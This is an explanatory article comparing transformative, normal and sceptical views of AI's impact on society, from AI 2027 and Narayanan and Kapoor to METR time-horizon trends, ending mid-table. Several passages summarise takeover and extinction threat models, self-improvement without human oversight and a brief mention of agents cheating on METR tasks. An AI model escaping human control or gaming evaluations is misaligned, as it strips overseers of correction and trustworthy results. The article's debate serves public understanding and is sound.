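# How much will AI change society? Views from transformative to normal to harmful

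## The three regions of the spectrum and who holds them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as translating, diagnosing, writing or programming. John McCarthy coined the term for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The current debate is mostly about large language models, which train on very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. OpenAI released one to the public in 2022 as the chatbot ChatGPT. Investment then rose steeply, and people have disagreed ever since about what the technology will do to society.

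Informed people in the transformative region of the spectrum expect AI to change human life more than the industrial revolution did, and within years. Those in the normal region compare AI to electricity, and expect very large effects that are spread over decades and remain under human control. Those in the counterproductive region think that much of what companies sell as AI does not work, or that it does society more harm than good. The regions overlap, and several of the people below could be placed in two, but each region has texts that state its view plainly. The main ones all came out in the first half of 2025.

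### The transformative region

"Transformative AI" began as a grantmaker's term. Karnofsky (2016) used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the kind of AI the Open Philanthropy Project cared about. He meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

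Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI counts as transformative if it passes any one of three tests:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
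- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He gave AI like this at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

Transformative AI is easily confused with two related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though Karnofsky used a stricter definition from Wikipedia that required it to do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every field. Both terms refer to what a system can do, whereas transformative AI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, refers to effects on the world. An AI that greatly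 sped up scientific research but was poor at everything else would therefore be transformative without being AGI.

The region's main recent text is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), five authors working as the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution, and calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the 2020s. The authors wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that are impressive but unreliable in 2025. OpenBrain then concentrates on models that are good at AI research. By early 2026, these let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them, and each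 better model helps to build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. China's leadership responds by nationalising the country's AI research. The authors wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one, and said that much of the work was guesswork.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than three of its authors' median dates for "strong AGI", the years by which each thought it as likely as not to have arrived. The three gave their estimates in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from late 2025 with leading proponents of the normal view. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well, but faster and cheaper. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint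 statement, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

People who build AI hold this view too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared self-improving AI to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) thought self-improving AI could arrive within two years, and expected change on a scale that nobody alive has experienced.

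Some people go further and speak of a once-in-a-species change. The phrase is a claim about scale and has no technical meaning. It doesn't specify a level of capability, a rate of growth or a date. Read literally, it is a stronger claim than Karnofsky's, because his definition rests on two precedents from the last 10,000 years or so.

### The normal region

The normal region takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor say the title phrase makes three claims.

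As a *description*, "normal technology" means today's AI is a tool, and thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate and not very useful for understanding its social effects. As a *prediction*, it means the large economic and social effects will take decades, and people and organisations will stay in control even of AI far more advanced than today's. As a *prescription*, it means society should treat AI as a tool and can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the middle of the range of outcomes they expect, and attach no probabilities to it. They also reject the idea of superintelligence, which they call incoherent in its usual form.

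The *AI 2027* team roughly accepts the description but rejects the prediction. In the joint statement, its members agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI could only come from long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace.

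The word "normal" has caused a good deal of confusion, because a normal technology can still have major effects. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan put AI "perhaps on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions". If he is right about the industrial revolution, AI could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so separating the two regions depends on speed and human control as well as size.

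In the "normal technology" view, AI can still have unpredictable and harmful effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that most observers were surprised by chatbot companions and by the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, while the widely expected wave of AI election manipulation had not come. They added that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but that it would not have shown they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued from history that new technologies have normally brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulators caught up.

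Economists call a technology of this kind a *general-purpose technology*. It comes into use across most of the economy but brings its benefits only after many further inventions and reorganisations. Factory electrification is the standard example, since owners had to reorganise production before electricity did much for them. This view also has supporters outside Princeton. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly welcomed the essay for arguing that adoption rather than invention sets the pace of change.

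### The counterproductive region

Before they wrote about normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about AI "that does not and cannot work as advertised". Writers in the counterproductive region start from that complaint and go much further. They charge that AI is useless for what its makers sell it for and that it does more harm than good. These charges are logically separate, since a product that works perfectly can still do damage and a useless one may do no more than waste money. In practice, most of these writers make both charges and connect them through hype.

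Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and AI researcher, built their book *The AI Con* (2025) on that connection. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of the book's first chapter, reproduces their definition of hype as exaggerating the merits of a person, product or technique that you absolutely must buy or invest in early, or else miss out on pleasure or profit. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, describes how hype leads to harm when somebody oversells an automated system, people rely on it for what they were told it could do, and then they or others get hurt. In one of their cases, a lawyer filed a brief in 2023 citing precedents he had found by asking ChatGPT. The other side could not find some of them, and the court fined him.

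In the extract, they do accept machine learning (software that picks up patterns from data) when its makers have given it a narrow purpose, tested it well and trained it on suitable data. Examples include spell-checkers and image tools that show radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. Part of their objection is to the word "AI", which a passage of the book, reprinted in Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025), calls a marketing term that refers to no coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026) traces this to the term's origin, when McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would cover a mix of research problems and appeal to a funder. If she is right, the question of how much "AI" will change society needs separate answers for different technologies, such as spell-checkers and chatbot therapists.

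Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, criticized the normal view in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education. She asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She denied that AI now works as advertised, and suggested that society may have grown used to the deception. She was equally critical of "doomers", who warn that superintelligence will destroy humanity, for exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring society's ability to respond. But she thinks that calling AI "normal" also implies a story, in which technology always moves towards progress. She wants people to examine AI as a matter of power and to remember that they can refuse it. She granted that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor might be ungenerous.

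Some scholars also defend refusal. In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah et al. (2026) found that people in education start out optimistic about new technology, even when they worry that it deepens inequality. Shah et al. argue that the rational starting point is caution and a readiness to say no, because an unproven technology such as generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could cause large-scale harm.

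### From capability to social effect

Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between improvements in AI and effects on society. The chain is also useful for describing the other views. The first link is *capability*, what a model can do at its best. The second is *dependable work*, whether the model does the job properly every time in a real workplace. The third is *adoption*, as people and firms take up products that rely on the model and reorganise around them. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life *diffusion*. Adoption may raise *growth*, which economists track partly through total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. The last link is *welfare*, whether people are better off, which growth figures do not measure.

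In law, for example, a review in the legal journal Jotwell counts a new version of a large language model as an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it as an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool as diffusion. Each step can fail even when the previous one has succeeded. A model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan notes in his slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The slides divide the process from invention to diffusion into four stages, each with its own kind of evidence and its own factors that slow it.

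| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers herding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool | The last mile from demonstration to finished product; the gap between capability and reliability |
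| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The transformative and normal views both add a feedback loop to this chain, but in different places. In *AI 2027*, the loop is inside the company, where a capable model does AI research that produces a more capable model. In Narayanan's slides, the loop depends on adoption. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from internet text and must now improve through use in the real world, as self-driving cars did over decades. The loop in *AI 2027* can run much faster because it doesn't have to wait for customers, insurers and courts.

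Much of the disagreement about speed comes from this. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a published reply by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, disputes six theses of the normal view, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress. Bender and Hanna instead think that sellers overstate what AI can do, and that when people adopt it anyway, it can leave people worse off.

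Watters's argument also implies that a chain starting with capability starts too late, because people with money and power have already chosen which capabilities to build. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America and concluded that engineers work to meet the criteria of the owners and government agencies that make their work possible.

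## How to place a view by size, speed, benefit and human control

People often arrange opinions about AI along a single line, which can mix different kinds of opinion. Edmondson's *AI Spectrum of Views* lists six: sceptical, cautious, adaptive, optimistic, exponential and apocalyptic. The sceptical view is a judgement on whether AI performs as well as claimed and who profits from it. "Cautious" describes a policy of testing and regulating AI before scaling it up. "Adaptive" is mostly about jobs, and "exponential" is mostly about speed. The transformative, normal and counterproductive regions have a similar problem, because the first two differ largely in speed and the last is about whether AI does any good.

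A view is easier to place when it gives separate answers to four questions:

- *Size.* How much of life does AI change, and how deeply?
- *Speed.* How many years does that take?
- *Benefit.* Are people better or worse off on balance?
- *Human control.* Can people steer the technology, or refuse it?

Views labelled "harmful" appear at both ends of Edmondson's line because the label describes only whether AI benefits people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Bender and Hanna think AI hurts people when companies oversell it and others rely on it. Both pairs think AI is bad for people, but they disagree sharply about how big a development it is. If next year's models work far better than this year's, that would therefore weaken the charge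 that AI is a fraud and strengthen the fear that it will become too powerful.

The speed of a change is also separate from its size. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought AI might have as large an effect as electricity in much less time, because it runs on information technology that already exists. They warned that such a large change happening so quickly could cause problems that electricity didn't. For instance, entrepreneurs might not have time to find new uses for the workers AI replaces.

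Human control raises a technical question and a social one. The technical question is whether the people running an AI system can make it do what they want and switch it off. The social question is whether citizens, workers and governments can decide how to use AI, or decline it, as Watters urges. Narayanan and Kapoor answer yes to both. They add that their arguments for slow economic change are largely separate from their arguments for human control, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other.

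### Published classifications

Several researchers have published their own ways of sorting these views, and none of them covers all four questions equally well.

To address size, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four earlier definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them unclear about how much change was enough to count as transformative. They then looked at the history of technology to find what transformative changes have in common. Such changes are *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They vary in how *broad* they are (how many parts of life they reach) and how *extreme* they are (how large they are for their time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these properties to define three levels.

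| Level | What AI changes irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, and so extremely that measures of human progress and well-being shift radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

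On this scale, AI with as much impact as electricity counts as "transformative", though Narayanan and Kapoor would call it "normal". Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" only for the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that governments could reach the bottom level without better AI, by using existing surveillance tools and autonomous weapons more widely. They also cautioned that the top level might arrive without the lower ones coming first as a warning. They left out racial and gender bias in AI systems because they thought people could reverse it to a significant degree, so the scale omits much of what critics of today's AI object to.

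In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort people by whether they expect AGI to transform society. *Transformationalists* expect it to, while *sceptics*, a more mixed group, don't believe AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how certain its members claim to be. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, is a strong transformationalist because he argued in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was bound to come and would transform humanity. Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he thought such a change likely only if current trends continued and superintelligence was technically feasible.

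Fisher and Severini trace the split to beliefs about history more than to technical knowledge. The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and what path technology follows in the long run. As one example of the danger of extrapolating curves, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that the curve of technological progress would be heading straight up by 2025 at the latest.

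They also put "how large?" before "good or bad?". That order suits a debate between people who expect extinction and people who expect utopia, but it fits Bender and Hanna's view poorly, because the harms they describe happen whether or not AI ever transforms society. On control, Fisher and Severini point out that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself by giving people a reason to race to build it first.

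Control is central to a conference paper from 2026 whose co-authors include Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe the following views:

- *Dominance.* Whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and gains enough military and economic power to overwhelm everyone else.
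- *Extinction.* Superintelligence arrives about as fast and is about as powerful, but humanity loses control of it and dies out or is permanently powerless.
- *Replacement.* AI takes over some or most human tasks, while states, markets and the basic structure of the economy survive.

The first two doctrines largely agree on size and speed but disagree about control. The third, replacement, includes both economists who expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys and people who expect almost nobody to have a job. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under replacement because the essays describe AI automating most jobs without upending the geopolitical order. But they also report that Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–25%, and they acknowledge that many experts fit more than one doctrine. A bigger gap is that all three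 doctrines assume AI works, so none fits someone who thinks it can't do the jobs its makers advertise.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues against choosing between views. He compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its continuity with earlier computing. He thinks all three comparisons hold at once. Because so many people could agree with that, the lenses are not much help in telling one person's view from another's. His five tests for whether AI has broken with the usual pattern of new technologies are more useful:

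- whether simple scaling trends still predict how well models perform;
- whether AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or events overwhelm them within months.

The most recent of these classifications, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), breaks the transformative view into parts. It describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Williams says each prediction combines a claim about direction, meaning where AI is heading, with a claim about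 speed and scale, so someone can accept the direction but reject the speed and scale.

Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics doubt the superintelligence perspective, partly because a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence. But they accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't dismiss models as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it plainly can, or claim that progress is about to stop. They also don't assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that a machine could never copy. Williams names Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among the people who hold this kind of view.

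He concedes that he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so sceptics must accept that it could be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He adds that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that change will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than the perspective's supporters expect.

Some of his sceptics may not accept the direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they reject the idea of superintelligence and deny that self-improvement would lead to it, because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI system. Knowing the direction is also of little use for deciding what to do without a date, since a government would prepare very differently for the same outcome in 2030 than in 2130.

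### A worked placement

Numbers make it harder for two people to use the same word for different forecasts. The table below compares six views on five questions. The first question is about size, the next two are about speed, and the last two are about benefit and control. Unlabeled answers come from the people who hold each view, and those marked "inferred" follow from something else they have written or said.

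World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Economists call growth of about 30% a year or more *explosive*. At 30%, output doubles in less than three years.

| View | Highest yearly growth of world output by 2035 | Year by which AI is as likely as not to do nearly all mental work | Years from invention to wide effect | Chance that AI does more harm than good | Chance that people can still stop AI in 2050 |
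|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland) | Over 30% if strong AGI comes by about 2030; ordinary if it comes in 2035 (inferred) | 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Under 5 (inferred) | No figure | Below half (inferred) |
| Scott Alexander | Under 30% (inferred) | 2034 | 10 | About 44% (inferred) | About half (inferred) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 3–4% (inferred) | After 2075 (inferred) | Decades | Below half (inferred) | Close to 100% (inferred) |
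| Daron Acemoglu | About 3% (inferred) | After 2035 (inferred) | More than 10 (inferred) | No figure | Close to 100% (inferred) |
| Bender and Hanna | About 3% (inferred) | Never (inferred) | Harm has already begun | Close to 100% (inferred) | Close to 100% (inferred) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No figure | No firm date | Very few (inferred) | Over 95% (Yudkowsky) | Close to zero if anyone builds superintelligence (inferred) |

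Scott Alexander gives more numbers of his own than anyone else in the table. He writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others. In his June 2026 blog post *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or international pause. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AGI's arrival and the point when AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 50% chance that the gap will be shorter than ten years and a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three.

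Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. That 30% applies to the remaining 80%, which adds 24 points and brings his total chance of harm to 44%. He puts the chance of extinction alone at about 20%.

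On human control, Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In his most likely scenario, that point comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, but he allows for AGI arriving much later and for a much longer gap between AGI and the point of no return. If the date of AGI and the length of the gap are independent, we can estimate from his figures that the chance of passing that point by 2050 is a little under half. He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before then.

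Where a view falls in the growth column depends on the cut-off year. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 but output only "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. A question that stops at 2035 therefore puts him closer to the sceptics than to Kokotajlo. It also splits the *AI 2027* team, because Lifland's median for strong AGI is 2035. If the question ran to 2045, all of them would be very far from the sceptics.

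The dates in the second column use two definitions. The joint statement in Asterisk uses a stricter threshold, strong AGI, than Alexander's 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so his date would probably be later under that definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's entry comes from the same statement, where they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor might object to having a row. When the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe the world in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think this kind of forecasting only makes sense within the superintelligence worldview. They also think people's choices could still lead to very different futures. Their growth figure is inferred from their expectation that AI will bring gradual, year-on-year improvement, as electricity and the internet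 did. Their answer on harm is inferred from their view that AI will bring real benefits along with problems such as inequality.

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% over ten years, and his growth entry uses that figure. He has also written at length about how the direction of technology depends on who holds power, so his row reflects the assumption that people can change course. Bender and Hanna give no numbers. Their entries are based on their view that "AI" is a marketing term for a mixed set of products, and on the subtitle of their book, *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*.

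Yudkowsky's figure comes from Amadori and colleagues, who took it from a Wikipedia list of experts' estimates. It refers to human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The growth question can't be used to place his and Soares's view, because extinction would leave no economy to measure. Economic output might even look very strong until shortly before then.

The table's rows show differences between people whom a single scale would group together. Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bender and Hanna all expect roughly ordinary growth, but they disagree about whether AI does people any good. Bender and Hanna agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about harm but disagree with them about almost everything else.

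### Sharing near-term predictions

Two people can also agree about the next few years and still belong in different regions. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The three spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

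In the joint statement that followed, both sides say AI may match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025. They also expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet.

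One prediction shared by both sides, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, now looks doubtful. By November 2026, according to Williams, AI had produced a computer-checked proof that appeared to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. A strict reader could still defend the prediction, since mathematics is not laboratory science and the second proof had a human author. But progress has been faster than either side expected, at least in mathematics.

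That doesn't settle which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves rapidly. They also said that disappointing models shouldn't count in their favour.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens later. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think those limits will hold, because AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Until recursive self-improvement either starts or fails to start, much of what happens will fit both views. The two sides already disagree about how much benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, which researchers can measure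 sooner.

### Being unsure and being moderate

Someone can be unsure which of these views is right and still think a future halfway between them is unlikely, so being undecided is not in itself a reason to choose a middle position.

Suppose one person gives a 25% chance to growth of 30% a year and a 75% chance to growth of 3%, which averages just under 10%. A second person is confident that growth will be 10%. Their average forecasts are nearly the same, but the first person thinks 10% growth won't happen. She might want to plan for 3% growth and insure against 30%, and a plan for 10% growth would suit neither case.

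Alexander is a real example of the first kind. His median date for AGI is later than Kokotajlo's and far earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, but his probabilities are widely spread. He gives a 25% chance to AGI by 2027 and another 25% to AGI after 2045. He says he includes the later dates partly to allow for the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong and the normal-technology view is right. His long-run forecast is even more divided. He gives a 20% chance to AIs that want to eliminate humanity and a 40% chance to a world in 2100 that its inhabitants would consider a utopia, so averaging these into a mildly pleasant future would misrepresent his view.

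Makrehchi also considers a range of outcomes, with most of the weight on predictable effects and some on extreme risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give only a median outcome in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so it isn't clear how much weight they put on outcomes far from it. Two people with the same median can disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and so about how much to spend on preventing it.

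Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about middle positions. They describe their view and *AI 2027* as two coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that mixing parts of each can produce an inconsistent one. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. If that is right, a reader who finds both accounts plausible would do better to give each a probability than to average them.

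## What the trends in AI capability show

The case for great change by 2030 starts from measurements of what AI models can do. For several years, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete has doubled at fairly regular intervals. If this continues, by about the end of the decade models will be able to complete projects that take a skilled person a year. People who expect AI to transform society add that AI with this ability could do much of the world's knowledge work, including the research that produces better AI. All of this relies on a few tests, which have become less informative as the models have improved.

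### How METR measures a time horizon

Most versions of the argument use a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A two-hour time horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

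METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
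3. Reviewers look at suspicious attempts and correct the score if the agent cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t))), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon. The number b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

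METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, shows how flat this curve can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its 50% time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% time horizon as 27 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.4. Doubling a task's length from 4 hours 49 minutes then lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%, and a second doubling lowers it to 31%. A small error in the measured success rate can therefore cause a large error in the estimated time horizon.

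The curve also averages very uneven results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Recent values and doubling times

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and re-estimated the values for 14 models. The table gives some of those values, along with two later ones.

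| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
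| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours or more | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January values are slightly out of date.

How fast the time horizon doubles depends on the year the measurement starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the set of tasks, and with the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper, although the two trends were also fitted to slightly different sets of models.

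METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It presents evidence on the abilities that matter most for automating AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the earlier set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

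### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are based on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks.

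The index has no natural unit, so its rate of change is more informative than its level. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model scored 167 in September 2026. A Russian article on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates 16.4 points a year since August 2025 using its own version of the index.

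In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and about every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. Both are close to the four months that people now often quote for METR's chart. The agreement is only modest support, because the rule comes from METR's own results and both measures rely on the same sort of task.

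Progress sped up in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures from about that time, but warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. It is less clear whether the pace has risen again since. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

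### Extending the trend to a year of work

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table shows how long that would take at three rates, counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart. It also includes other starting points, because Mythos's true time horizon could easily have been 8.5 or 55 hours if the uncertainty is similar to that for Opus 4.6. The last row starts from four hours, which is Naam's reading of METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos.

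| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 15 months (August 2027) | 21 months (February 2028) | 36 months (May 2029) |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 20 months (January 2028) | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
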